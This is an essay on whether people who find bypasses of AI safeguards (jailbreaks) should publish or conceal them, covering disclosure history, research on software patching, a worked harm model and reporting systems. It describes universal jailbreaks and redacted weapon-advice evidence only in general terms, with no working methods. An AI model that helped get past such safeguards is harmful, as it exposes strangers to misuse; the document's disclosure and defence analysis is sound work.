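# Publishing or Concealing Known Bypasses of AI Safeguards

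## What a bypass is and what publishing one can mean

AI developers use safeguards, which are controls meant to stop an AI system from giving harmful help or taking harmful actions. People inside and outside the companies keep finding ways past these controls, called bypasses. Whoever finds a bypass has to decide whom to tell, how much to tell them and when. People who made and broke locks, ciphers and software argued over the same decision long before AI companies, researchers and governments did.

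Some safeguards are built into the model. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), quoted in *Vulnerability disclosure for AI safeguards* (Parsons, 2026), lists refusal training, which teaches a model to decline certain requests, and unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge from it. Other safeguards operate outside the model. These are mainly classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests or outputs and block those they classify as harmful.

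In an invented example, a bookseller runs a chat assistant that is not supposed to give away the endings of novels, the solutions of crosswords or the scores of recorded football matches. The developer trains the model to refuse all three kinds of request and adds a classifier that checks each draft answer for spoilers. If the assistant names the murderer in a detective story once and nobody can make it happen again, that is an error. If a customer finds a way of asking that gets the ending repeatedly, the customer has a bypass, which for language models is often called a jailbreak. The bypass is narrow if it gets only the ending of that novel or of a few, and universal if the same technique gets endings, solutions and scores.

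Universal bypasses exist for real systems too. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026), Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager, and Adam Gleave, who heads the safety-testing non-profit FAR.AI, write that research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal bypasses in two of four leading models. Narrow bypasses can matter as much. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that an alleged one in cybersecurity led the US government to shut down access to Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 within days of its launch.

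### Levels of detail and audiences

Concealing and publishing are the two ends of a scale that runs from telling nobody about a bypass to publicly posting the working method and the output it produced. Most real decisions fall somewhere in between, depending on how much detail goes to which audience. Five levels of detail are worth distinguishing.

| Level of detail | What a notice about the bookseller's assistant would contain |
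|---|---|
| Existence | Someone has got past the spoiler safeguard |
| Severity and fix status | The bypass unlocks all three kinds of spoiler; the developer has fixed it for novels only |
| Class of weakness | The classifier misjudges one general type of answer |
| Working method | The exact steps, ready to copy |
| Harmful output | The murderer's name |

If a notice about a bypass includes the working method, attackers can use it directly. A notice that describes only the class of weakness shows other defenders where to look. It also gives attackers a place to start, but they still have to work out the method themselves.

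Researchers disagree about how much of a bypass to publish. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would keep full prompts and harmful outputs confidential, but would let researchers describe their work at a high level once the vendor has fixed the problem or an agreed period has ended. In *Securing AI* (2022), Andrew Lohn and Wyatt Hoffman, then at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, wanted disclosures to include working exploits, because a security team may have no other way to find out whether its own customised model is vulnerable. They thought the risk was small because exploits against machine learning were brittle and often failed outside the laboratory. That premise is now out of date, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Russian cybercriminals have already used jailbreaks in their attacks.

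Disclosure also has five possible audiences, with different needs. The vendor needs the working method, and usually a sample of the output, to reproduce the failure. Other vendors need the method if it works on their models. A government may want to know how serious the bypass is and how long it has gone unfixed. Customers have to decide whether to keep using the product and with what precautions. Lohn and Hoffman argue that disclosure should serve customers more than it does, since they bear whatever risk the vendor cannot remove. The public includes researchers and journalists, but also attackers.

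Some details of a finding can therefore be public while others stay secret. The bookseller's developer might get all five levels, its customers the severity and fix status, and the public a single line saying that a bypass existed. A researcher may not even know whether to tell the application's developer or the model's, because many applications run on another company's model, as Piao, Li and Woods (2025) point out in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*.

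### From locks to software

After the American A. C. Hobbs picked famous English locks made by Bramah and Chubb, people quarrelled over whether the weaknesses of locks should be discussed openly. Some well-meaning people feared that the discussion taught dishonesty. Hobbs and Dodd (1853) replied in *Rudimentary Treatise on the Construction of Locks* that rogues "already know much more than we can teach them".

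George Price took the opposite view. In *A treatise on fire & thief-proof depositories and locks and keys*, he complained that Hobbs had "taught every lock-picker in England how to do it", provided the lock-picker had the tools and the dexterity. Yet by Price's own account, the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* had explained the method nearly twenty years earlier and hardly anyone had noticed until a famous demonstration made it widely known. The treatise also contains evidence for the other side. Price records that Bramah refitted the picked lock with its newer improvements and put it back on display with its old challenge. Exposure had prompted a repair, but the repair did not protect customers who already had older locks on their doors.

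In 1883, thirty years after the lock treatise, the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs published six rules for military ciphers. The second, now known as Kerckhoffs's principle, is that a cipher should not need to be secret and should cause no trouble if the enemy captures it. Only the key stays secret, because a key is short and easy to replace. The American mathematician Claude Shannon later stated the assumption as "the enemy knows the system".

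This is a strong reason to be open about how a safeguard works in general, but it is less useful for deciding how to handle a bypass that hasn't been fixed. An army that loses a key can issue a new one, while an AI developer whose safeguard has failed may have to retrain a model or rebuild a classifier, and attackers can use the bypass in the meantime.

In software, some researchers practised full disclosure, which means publishing every detail of a flaw to everyone at once. The computer scientists Steven Bellovin and Randy Bush gave the reasoning in 2002, writing that hiding a flaw makes it less likely to be repaired and more likely to be exploited. But under full disclosure, attackers learn the method on the same day as the vendor. Coordinated disclosure developed as a compromise in which the finder tells the vendor first, allows limited time for a fix and then tells the public. Since 1988,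 the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has received reports, passed them to all affected vendors and managed publication.

Full disclosure survived as the finder's last resort. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, note that when a software vendor refuses to acknowledge a flaw, the finder can only disclose it publicly and argue the case in public. They also describe coordinated disclosure working for AI, in a case where researchers who had found a way to extract training data from ChatGPT told OpenAI privately and published only after 90 days.

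### Where a bypass differs from a software bug

A programmer can often fix a bug in code in one place. Developers shape a model's behaviour through training data, so there is rarely a single faulty line to correct. Four differences follow, and each makes some part of coordinated disclosure harder.

**Behaviour is probabilistic.** A model can answer the same request differently on different occasions, and its makers expect some answers to be wrong. Cattell and colleagues use a spam filter to show how this affects which failures are worth reporting. A vendor learns almost nothing from one junk message that slips through, and even thousands may call for no more than a routine update of the training data, but an easy, repeatable way around the filter is worth a report. The finder of a bypass therefore has to show how often it works, and a vendor may answer that the sample was too small or unfairly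 chosen. Some failures, though, are serious enough that a developer will treat a single occurrence as unacceptable. Reports also get harder to check with time, because users of a hosted model often cannot see which version they are using, and after a fix nobody outside the developer can reproduce the original failure.

**A fix may work only partly and may block harmless requests.** Lohn and Hoffman describe a competition to protect image classifiers against subtly altered pictures. The winning entry lowered accuracy from 79 to 62 per cent, and the alterations still worked more than half the time. The figures are old and concern images, but safeguards on chat assistants face the same kind of trade-off. If the bookseller's developer tightens the classifier until it blocks every ending, the assistant may also refuse to say how a novel begins.

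Vendors and outside testers disagree about how far bypasses can be fixed. Piao and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying that model security issues "are not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly", and quote a similar statement from Google. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that developers can usually implement a fix once they know of a bypass, and that some methods block a whole class of bypasses from a few examples. Both claims can be true, because a developer can quickly block one technique and still have a model that the next technique will get past.

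An embargo that lasts "until the fix" has no clear end if the fix is never complete. The lack of a complete fix can also become a reason not to disclose a flaw at all. Lohn and Hoffman report that the British government does not disclose flaws in software that is "vulnerable-by-design", reasoning that repairing one of them brings no security benefit. They warn that applying the same reasoning to machine learning would leave many users unaware of their risks. Software has had a milder form of the problem of difficult repairs. Fixes for Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in computer processors, came slowly and made machines slower.

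**One technique may affect several vendors.** Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues observe in *Position* (2024) that attacks on AI generally do not depend on a particular model. A finder who tells one vendor, waits for its fix and then publishes may give attackers a method that works against all the others. Lohn and Hoffman stressed the opposite case, in which a system adapts to its user and a weakness exists only in that copy. Because either can happen, a useful report names the models on which the finder tried the technique. Shared flaws are familiar in software, where many programs import the same library, and they are a large part of what a coordinator such as CERT/CC handles.

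**The evidence may itself be dangerous.** A researcher can often prove a software bug by showing access to a harmless test file, but proving that a model gives weapons advice requires producing some of that advice. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, about a universal bypass and attached screenshots of harmful answers, with the evidence of instructions for a chemical weapon redacted. He received only an automated reply. Redaction protects against leaks but gives the recipient less to check. If harmful output has already been made public, fixing the bypass cannot recall it.

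### Whether AI needs its own rules

Cattell and colleagues note that the standard definition of a vulnerability requires harm to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a component, and that many AI failures do not fit it. They propose the wider term "flaw" for any unexpected model behaviour outside the intent and scope of the model's design. Under their proposal, the vendor records that intent and scope in an extended model card, a public document on what the model is for and what its known limits are. A reporter submits samples of the unwanted behaviour, and the vendor checks whether the samples support the report and whether the behaviour violates the card. If the vendor rejects the report, the reporter can appeal to an independent panel, which may look at the vendor's confidential data.

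Under this scheme, the bookseller's bypass is a flaw because the card promises no spoilers. Its weakness is that the vendor writes the card. The proposal uses scope mainly to exclude known problems that the vendor cannot or will not fix within a year, and a vendor could exclude its most awkward bypasses this way. Cattell and colleagues partly guard against this by letting the panel recommend publishing a harmful issue that falls outside the card, if it arises in common use.

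On the rival view, only the outcome matters. A command that makes a system leak private data exposes a vulnerability, whether it was sent to a database or a language model. The Software Engineering Institute's *On Managing Vulnerabilities in AI/ML Systems* (2021) defines a vulnerability broadly enough to fit this view, as any set of conditions or behaviours that allows someone to violate an explicit or implicit security policy. Grotto and Dempsey (2021), in *Vulnerability Disclosure and Management for AI/ML Systems*, also favoured applying existing disclosure policy to AI, partly because so many organisations were adopting the technology without knowing its weaknesses.

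The outcome-based view doesn't specify which outcomes count. Piao and colleagues found that vendors are more willing to accept AI reports about broken data access or authorisation than reports labelled as jailbreaks or harmful output. They defend this distinction by arguing that nobody expects the makers of a spell-checker to stop it from correcting abusive letters. NVIDIA instead distinguishes the model from the application around it, and holds that an entry in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, should if appropriate name the application and not the model. The spell-checker comparison is weakest for a developer that has trained its model to refuse certain requests and set a classifier to watch for them, because that developer has stated a policy that a bypass violates.

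Even then, the old rules do not settle how long an embargo should last or what a report may contain. Bieringer and colleagues call the attempt to adapt existing processes "doomed to fail", partly because companies keep their models and data confidential, which makes reports hard to verify. The cause of a failure is also hard to trace, so nobody may take responsibility for it, and a fix may not exist when the waiting period ends. For that last problem, they suggest that organisations collect harmful inputs and share them in batches for the next round of hardening. They also say that reports need not record which weaknesses exist, since virtually all models have them. That goes too far for anyone choosing between products, because the tests that Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe found universal bypasses in two of four models, so the models evidently differed.

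British officials have taken a middle position. The AI Security Institute's *From bugs to bypasses*, written with the NCSC, explores how far methods from cyber security can help. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, the two bodies broadly welcomed public programmes for reporting bypasses but left open how to handle attacks that transfer between models, how to judge severity without knowing where a model is used, and how public the programmes should be.

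A trial of the adaptive approach began in July 2026, when researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool for reporting AI flaws. It can send a report into CERT/CC's existing system. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU researchers help close a critical security gap across AI platforms* explains that specialists there review the report and, if warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected developers, vendors and integrators. The tool is new and depends on AI companies choosing to respond.

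## When publication helps defenders and when it helps attackers

A tool like FLARE-AI can send a finding to the vendor, but someone must still decide whether to tell anyone else. Computer security experts often say there is no security through obscurity, while a Second World War slogan warned that loose lips sink ships. The legal scholar Peter Swire argued in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004) that either slogan can be right, depending on how much disclosure helps attackers who would otherwise have missed the weakness and how much it helps defenders notice and repair it.

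In Swire's model, information should be published if disclosure mostly helps defenders, as with open-source software, and kept secret if it mostly helps attackers, as with military defences. If both sides would gain a lot, the information should be shared with selected defenders, and if neither would gain much, it is effectively public already. A serious bypass that hasn't been fixed should usually be shared selectively, because both the vendor and attackers could use the method. Once a complete fix is in place, attackers gain little from the method, and the case for publishing it is much stronger.

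Swire also explained why secrecy protects computers less well than armies. A hidden defence works best against the first attack, but hackers can easily attack a firewall or a mass-market program repeatedly and learn from each attempt. People can probe a chat assistant just as easily, so a vendor cannot count on a bypass staying unknown just because nobody has published it. How long it stays unknown matters a great deal, but Swire's model is little help in estimating this because he rates its factors only as high or low, without numbers, as Shostack observed on his blog in *Swire on Disclosure* (2004).

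### The case for publishing

The main argument for publishing is that it makes vendors act. A vendor that leaves a bypass open bears only part of the resulting harm, so it has too little reason to hurry. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models this problem for software. In the model, a public body sets how long a flaw stays private, and the vendor chooses when to release a patch. The vendor typically releases it later than would be best for society. The public body can reduce the total harm by shortening the private period, and a longer period does not always lead to a better patch.

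Much of that pressure comes from the deadline, though, and a deadline can be enforced without publishing the method. A vendor has a reason to hurry if it expects its customers to read next month that a severe bypass is still open, but it also has a reason to ask for secrecy. In *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, a follow-up to his model, Swire separated the effect of disclosure on security from its effect on a company's position in the market. A vendor that asks for secrecy on security grounds may be protecting its sales, and it should be able to say what it is doing with the time that secrecy gives it.

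Publication also lets outsiders check a developer's claims. If the bookseller's developer announces that it has fixed the spoiler bypass, a customer who knows the method can try it on the current assistant, and a researcher can try variations. Without the method, both have to trust the developer. A few outside testers working in confidence could check the fix with less risk, but the public would then have to trust testers whom the developer may have chosen and paid.

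Customers who know about an unfixed bypass can take precautions, such as withdrawing a feature or having staff review the answers. Experience with software suggests many will do nothing. *Upgraded Software and Embedded Improvements* (2024) tracks server software at more than 150,000 medium and large American organisations between 2000 and 2018. Of these, 57 per cent used software with severe vulnerabilities even when secure versions were available, and some did not install an update even after news that it repaired a severe flaw. Customers of a hosted AI model have less to do, because the developer can change it for everyone at once.

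AI companies can also learn from each other's failures. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want them to share data on bypasses and on the measures that stopped them, much as companies share crash data from self-driving cars. They report that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has brokered an agreement to do this among members including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Private exchange gives those companies most of the benefit of publication, but it doesn't help a small developer outside the group, or a university researcher looking for a general remedy, who would need to know at least the class of weakness.

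### The case for concealing

If a researcher publishes a working bypass before developers fix the flaw, people who could never have found the method themselves can use it immediately. For this reason, Barton-Cooper and Gleave consider it unsafe to post a powerful bypass on social media. They cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking to get help with weapons and with planning attacks.

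The attackers who gain most from a publication are skilled enough to use a method but not to discover it, a range that Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) call the "Goldilocks zone" in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*. The usual argument for publishing is that serious attackers already know the method. Shevlane and Dafoe accept that this reduces the harm, but they object to judging by the most capable attackers alone. An intelligence service with its own researchers may learn nothing new, and someone who cannot follow the explanation gains nothing unless it includes steps ready to copy. Such steps widen the zone to include people with hardly any skill.

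Shevlane and Dafoe also reject the excuse that another researcher will soon publish the same thing. If every researcher reasons that way, they all publish. Shevlane and Dafoe advise researchers to ask what decision they would want the whole field to make.

Concealment is easier to defend when a fix will be slow or partial, because the method stays useful to attackers long after publication. In 2003 a researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key. By his own account, no simple and completely effective remedy existed short of giving up master keys. Locksmiths accused him of irresponsibility. Shevlane and Dafoe attribute the dispute to a clash of cultures, since he came from computer security, where fixes are usually cheap. But silence would also have kept landlords from learning of the weakness and deciding whether to change the locks on the few doors where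 it mattered most.

Harmful output such as weapons instructions is still dangerous after the bypass is fixed, so it should stay private. But that is no reason for a vendor to hide when the failure happened, how severe it was or whether the bypass still works.

### A worked example

The balance between these arguments depends on a few quantities, and a calculation with invented numbers shows which ones matter most. Suppose someone finds a bypass of the bookseller's spoiler safeguard, and we measure the harm as the share of attackers who know the method multiplied by the number of days the bypass stays open. One unit is then the harm done when every attacker knows the method for one day.

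Suppose 10 per cent of attackers would find the bypass by themselves. Publishing the method would raise that share to 90 per cent, while publishing only the bypass's existence and severity would raise it to 15 per cent, because the news would prompt more people to look for it.

| What happens over one year | Calculation | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| The developer conceals the bypass and never fixes it | 10% × 365 days | 36.5 |
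| After a 60-day embargo the finder publishes the method, and a fix follows 15 days later | 10% × 60 + 90% × 15 | 19.5 |
| After the embargo the finder publishes the method, and no fix comes | 10% × 60 + 90% × 305 | 280.5 |
| After the embargo the finder publishes only existence and severity, and no fix comes | 10% × 60 + 15% × 305 | 51.8 |
| The same limited notice appears, and warned customers halve the later harm | 10% × 60 + half of (15% × 305) | 28.9 |

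Publishing the method causes about half as much harm as a year of concealment if a fix follows promptly, but nearly eight times as much if no fix follows. On these numbers, publishing is less harmful than concealment only if the fix arrives within about 34 days of publication.

The fix also has to be almost complete. Suppose it arrives on day 75 but lets 7 per cent of the misuse continue for the rest of the year. Because 90 per cent of attackers now know the method, the total rises to about 38 units, slightly more than under concealment.

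The table uses an assumption unfavorable to concealment, that a developer under no pressure does nothing for a year. If the developer quietly fixed the bypass within 195 days, concealment would lead to no more harm than the embargo followed by publication and a fix. A complete fix on day 60, with the method published afterwards, would lead to the least harm, at 6 units. In this calculation, publishing the method early reduces harm only if it brings the fix forward.

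When no fix is possible, partial disclosure does 51.8 units of harm instead of 280.5. It is still worse than silence unless the warning leads customers to cut the later harm by at least a third. A bookseller that can switch its assistant off for a while could manage that easily, but a firm whose business depends on its assistant might not.

### What happened with software flaws

The example relies on assumptions about how vendors and attackers react. Researchers have tried to measure these reactions for software. In *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure* (2006), Arora, Nandkumar and Telang wrote that the best policy depends critically on how disclosure and patching change the frequency of attacks.

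**Vendors patch flaws faster when the flaws are made public.** In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang (2010) combined records from CERT/CC and the security website SecurityFocus. They estimated that disclosure made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. Vendors also responded faster to severe flaws than to minor ones.

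If the daily chance of a patch is constant, an effect of that size would shorten an average wait of 100 days to about 40. In the worked example, 100 days of silence leads to 10 units of harm, while publishing the method at once and waiting 40 days for the fix leads to 36. The faster fix does not make up for nine times as many informed attackers. A notice that gave only the flaw's existence and severity, but put the same pressure on the vendor, would lead to only 6 units. We can only guess whether such a notice about an AI bypass would push a developer as hard, but this comparison is the best argument for disclosing early without the method.

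**Repairing flaws may not leave fewer to find.** In *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?*, Eric Rescorla (2005) doubted that finding and repairing flaws was worth much. A repair helps if attackers would have found the same flaw anyway, or if repairs gradually leave fewer flaws to find. Rescorla examined public database records of flaws discovered in several widely used operating systems and found little evidence that the rate of discovery was declining. His data were consistent with a constant rate.

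His doubt applies with some force to AI because testers have found many universal bypasses in some leading models. If a developer closes one and attackers move to the next, the harm continues after the fix, contrary to the assumption in the worked example. When so many bypasses exist, publishing one more also adds less to what skilled attackers can already do. The developer gains far more from a report that helps it close a whole class of bypasses than from one that helps it close a single bypass.

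**Attacks come sooner and stop sooner.** *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (Mitra and Ransbotham, 2015) provides the most direct evidence on attackers. It compares flaws that became public through full disclosure with flaws that went through limited disclosure, in which the finder tells vendors or security companies first. Mitra and Ransbotham's summary for LSE Business Review describes a sample of 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems at 960 firms. The alerts date from 2006 and 2007, according to Bhattacharya's course summary of the paper, and the researchers matched them to entries in the US National Vulnerability Database.

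Attacks spread faster and reached more of the firms after full disclosure than after limited disclosure, and firms not yet attacked faced a higher daily risk of a first attack. The total number of attacks was about the same under both policies because attacks on fully disclosed flaws also ended sooner. Mitra and Ransbotham think defenders put countermeasures in place faster and attackers moved on, so they do not conclude from their results that limited disclosure is better.

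Their earlier analysis, *The Impact of Immediate Disclosure on Attack Diffusion and Volume*, also used data from 960 clients of a security provider. It found a slight rise in the share of systems attacked and a slight fall in the total volume of attacks. The two papers probably share much of their data, so they do not confirm each other independently. Alerts also count failed attempts, so they do not directly measure damage.

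The effect of full disclosure was larger when people reported many flaws at once, which suggests that attackers pick times when security staff are already stretched. A developer dealing with several bypasses in the same week would have a similar problem.

*Are Markets for Vulnerabilities Effective?*, by Ransbotham, Mitra and Ramsey, found that selective sharing did better than full disclosure. The researchers used two years of security alerts to study programmes that reward people for reporting flaws responsibly. Attacks spread less widely under these programmes, the risk of exploitation was lower and attackers made fewer attempts, although critics had feared that the information would leak.

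**Releasing working exploit code before a patch helps attackers.** Cyentia's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 7*, written with the security company Kenna, drew on 6 billion vulnerabilities, a figure that must count the same flaw on many machines. When someone released working exploit code before the patch, exploitation began 98 days earlier on average. Part of that gap may exist because attractive flaws draw both exploit writers and criminals. Still, the result fits the worked example, in which nearly all the harm of publication comes from the days between the release of the method and the fix.

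**Attackers often find flaws on their own.** In the example, an embargo followed by publication and a quick fix is better than a year of silence only if more than about 4.4 per cent of attackers would have found the bypass independently. *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* reaches a similar conclusion using a game-theoretic model of software vendors, users and a hacker. In that model, disclosing a flaw through an update can be the best policy only when the hacker can search with little effort for flaws that the vendor doesn't know about.

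Recent evidence suggests that such searching is getting easier. According to IT Brief New Zealand's *Qualys warns attackers exploit flaws before disclosure* (2026), the security company Qualys examined more than a billion records of known exploited vulnerabilities at over 10,000 organisations and found that attackers began exploiting a flaw, on average, one day before its public disclosure. The sample contains only flaws that attackers exploited, so it cannot show how often a hidden flaw stays hidden. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) also reports that independent rediscovery of software flaws is rising as AI models get better at finding them. If the same is true of bypasses, concealing them for a long time protects less than it used to.

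### Whether the lessons carry over to AI

Shevlane and Dafoe warned AI researchers against copying disclosure practices from computer security. They wrote after OpenAI withheld the largest version of its text generator GPT-2 in 2019 for fear that it would be used to mass-produce fake news. OpenAI called the staged release "an experiment in responsible disclosure". Critics also compared the release to software security. One of two students who rebuilt and published a version of the model pointed out that software researchers often wait only about a month before publishing, while OpenAI was waiting several.

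Shevlane and Dafoe argue that disclosure works well for software flaws because programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, users can get it over the internet, and other people would probably have found the flaw anyway.

Misuse of AI often exploits ordinary social life rather than flaws in software. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of criminals who faked a chief executive's voice on the phone. No patch can stop people from trusting a familiar voice. Software that detects artificial speech is only a partial solution, since it would have to monitor calls and would sometimes flag real people, and attackers can train their systems to evade it. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security. They did not consider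 the other benefits of open science, which might outweigh the harm.

Shevlane and Dafoe wrote about research that people might misuse, such as a new text generator, whereas a bypass concerns a particular safeguard, which a company can usually change. By their criteria, the ease of changing a hosted model centrally counts in favour of disclosure. The case for disclosure is much weaker for an open-weight model, which anyone can download and keep, because the developer can release a safer version but cannot make attackers give up the old one. Publishing a working method for such a model resembles the unfixable case in the worked example.

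Shevlane and Dafoe also expected that large technology companies would often be the most likely to discover a relevant insight themselves, so they would learn less from publication. That expectation has not held up well for bypasses. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that researchers keep finding universal bypasses in the most advanced models, including one that obtained help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's flagship. Developers evidently need outsiders' findings, but they could learn them just as well from private reports as from public ones.

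The software studies also leave out a difference in who is harmed. A company attacked through a flaw in its server is the victim and can install the patch, but when someone uses a bypass to get help with a crime, the victims are mostly strangers who will never read a notice about the model and have nothing to install. A public warning helps most where the customer is also at risk, such as a firm whose assistant can reach private records, and least with weapons advice, where nearly all the protection has to come from the developer.

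## Coordinated disclosure step by step

When the developer has to provide most of the protection, a report must reach someone there who can act on it. Software companies have an established process for this. ISO/IEC 29147, the international standard on vulnerability disclosure, covers how vendors receive reports and tell the public about fixes. Its companion, ISO/IEC 30111, covers the investigation and repair between those two steps. If a flaw affects several vendors, or a vendor doesn't respond, a coordinator such as CERT/CC can take over communication with them.

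To see how far the routine applies to AI, suppose a customer finds a universal bypass of the bookseller's assistant and wants to report it properly. She suspects it also works on other companies' assistants. Her report has to go through intake, reproduction, notice to other affected vendors, a fix, a retest and publication.

### What a vendor needs before the first report

The NCSC and the AI Security Institute (AISI) looked at what a vendor should have in place before it invites reports. They started from the NCSC's Vulnerability Disclosure Toolkit, which was written for ordinary software, and drew on AISI's experience of judging a public competition to attack AI agents. According to Professional Security, they suggested good practice for two kinds of scheme, Safeguard Bypass Bounty Programmes and Safeguard Bypass Disclosure Programmes.

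Their main precondition is that the developer already has sound basic security practices, because sorting and managing reports can take a lot of work. They also want the developer to review its own safeguards and deal with the first weaknesses it finds before the programme opens. If the bookseller's developer skipped this review, its staff might spend the first month reading a hundred reports of a weakness they could have quickly found themselves.

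The other principles Infosecurity Magazine lists are a clearly defined scope, so that participants know what counts as success, and reports that are easy to track and reproduce, for instance through unique identifiers and tools for copying and sharing. The two bodies hoped that such programmes would keep safeguards effective after release and encourage a culture of responsible disclosure, but warned that having a programme does not by itself make a model safer.

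Besides the questions about transfer, severity and openness, they left three others for further research: what incentives participants need, whether other areas of cyber security have methods worth borrowing, and how developers should mitigate the weaknesses that people report. The last question is the most awkward for a disclosure programme, because the usual process for software relies on vendors generally knowing how to repair a flaw once they understand it.

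### Intake

In software, the finder looks up the vendor's security contact, sends a report and gets an acknowledgement. Our customer may not know where to send her report. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 reporting systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations for *FLARE-AI*, the study behind the reporting tool of that name. Many of the AI researchers they spoke to did not know about existing reporting routes, particularly OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Even fewer knew about coordinators such as CERT/CC.

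Of the 12 systems, 3 allow anonymous reports, 9 allow public disclosure and 8 coordinate with other organisations. The position is worse than these figures suggest for someone who has found a bypass. Only four of the systems belong to AI developers, two to OpenAI and one each to Anthropic and Google. Three of those four are for security vulnerabilities, and the fourth, OpenAI's form for reporting content, is not among the nine that allow public disclosure. Some of the nine may therefore not accept bypasses at all. The researchers also chose prominent systems, so someone who finds a flaw in a lesser-known company's model may have fewer options.

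Anonymity matters because the customer may have broken the assistant's terms of use by testing it. Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, summarise proposals that they and 32 co-authors made in 2025. They point out that terms of service may forbid "reverse engineering" or "automatic data collection", and that a broad reading of such terms deters people from looking for flaws. They want developers to offer a safe harbour, which is a promise not to take legal action unless there is evidence that a researcher broke the company's rules for research. They also want a reporting interface that lets an anonymous finder keep talking to the developer while it reproduces and fixes the flaw. Many developers provide only an ordinary company email address, which does not allow this.

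Some reporting channels don't let finders describe how they bypassed a safeguard. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave used the feedback buttons in Google's product, they could mark an answer as unsafe but could not describe the method that had produced it. Google did not acknowledge the report or let them track it. In their experience, finders usually needed a personal contact on the right team to get attention, and most finders don't have one.

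They also suggest that a developer may have a legal reason to leave a report unanswered, since recording a known risk could create evidence for a later negligence suit. That incentive is plausible, but an email could just as easily go unanswered because the developer has too few people handling reports.

### Reproduction

The vendor's engineers next try to reproduce the failure. A software report typically names the affected version and gives steps for reproducing the flaw, often with a small demonstration. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), which covers flaws that OpenAI finds in other organisations' software, also requires a review before the report goes out. A security engineer reviews every finding made by an automated system, and another engineer reviews every finding made by a security engineer, which spares the recipient some false alarms.

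Developers told Longpre and colleagues that, besides the model's name, they need to know its version, how the user accessed it and the user's location, which can matter because of local laws. Claude, for example, comes in several families, versions and modes, and people use it through Anthropic's website, its API or other companies' products. Most reporting systems ask only for the model's name or leave the other details to a free-text box.

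The forms also differ in length, from 7 fields on OpenAI's form at the bounty platform Bugcrowd to 53 on the one for MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI. Finders wanted short forms, but recipients wanted thorough ones. FLARE-AI is designed to satisfy both by requiring only six fields and showing others when earlier answers make them relevant.

The report then has to show how often the bypass works. Longpre and Appel recommend including statistics on how often the unwanted output appears for relevant requests, along with timestamps, steps to reproduce the flaw and the policy it violates. If the customer gets a spoiler in 13 of 20 attempts, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 43 to 82 per cent. With 130 successes in 200 attempts, the range narrows to about 58 to 71 per cent. If the developer's engineers then got only 5 spoilers in 200 attempts,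 they could reasonably conclude that they were testing a different version or following different steps. Twenty attempts by the customer and a handful by the engineers might be too few to settle a disagreement about whether the bypass works.

More attempts also produce more of the output that the safeguard is meant to block, which is serious for weapons advice but harmless for crossword solutions. Possessing sexual images of children as evidence can be a crime, whatever the finder's purpose. Only one of the 12 systems, the AI Incident Database, gave finders guidance on this. Child-safety experts warned Longpre and colleagues that a reporting form could inadvertently spread illegal material.

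### Notice to other affected vendors

If the customer's technique also works on four other companies' assistants, those companies need to hear about it before the public does. If it were a software vulnerability, she could leave the notifications to CERT/CC. Barton-Cooper and Gleave stress that under this arrangement no single vendor owns the finding or can suppress it indefinitely.

AI companies do not by default pass on the reports they receive, so the finder has to notify each affected company herself, as Longpre and colleagues note. She has to fill in several forms, each with its own questions and rules about what she may share. Researchers often asked Longpre and colleagues where to report a flaw affecting several developers, and the answer was often to use several systems. According to Longpre and Appel, many finders report to only one developer. A confidentiality agreement with the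 first vendor may also leave it unclear whether a finder is allowed to tell the second. The newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026) concludes that universal bypasses are "coordination problems, not single-vendor bugs", and advises companies to decide how they will handle AI findings before large numbers arrive.

Longpre and Appel propose a Disclosure Coordination Center that would receive standard reports and send them to everyone who might have to act, including model developers, hosting services, application makers and government agencies. It would also set the delay before sensitive flaws are made public and handle requests to extend it. FLARE-AI provides part of this function by letting a finder fill in one report and choose to send it to several developers, coordinators and databases. She can also download the report and distribute it herself, without the system storing it.

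Barton-Cooper and Gleave would give a similar body more power. Their clearing house would check the identity of people submitting bypasses, grade the reports itself and notify all affected companies and relevant government bodies at the same time. After the embargo, it would pay the finder from a fund supplied by the developers. It would also publish figures on how often bypasses occur, how severe they are and how long each model's developer takes to fix them.

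A central body would save finders a lot of work, but it would also hold working bypasses for many unrepaired models, making it an attractive target for thieves. Each extra recipient also makes a leak more likely. If each of ten vendors had a 2 per cent chance of leaking a report during the embargo, the chance of at least one leak would be about 18 per cent. The body could reduce this risk by first sending vendors only the class of weakness and a safe test, then releasing the full method to those whose models fail the test.

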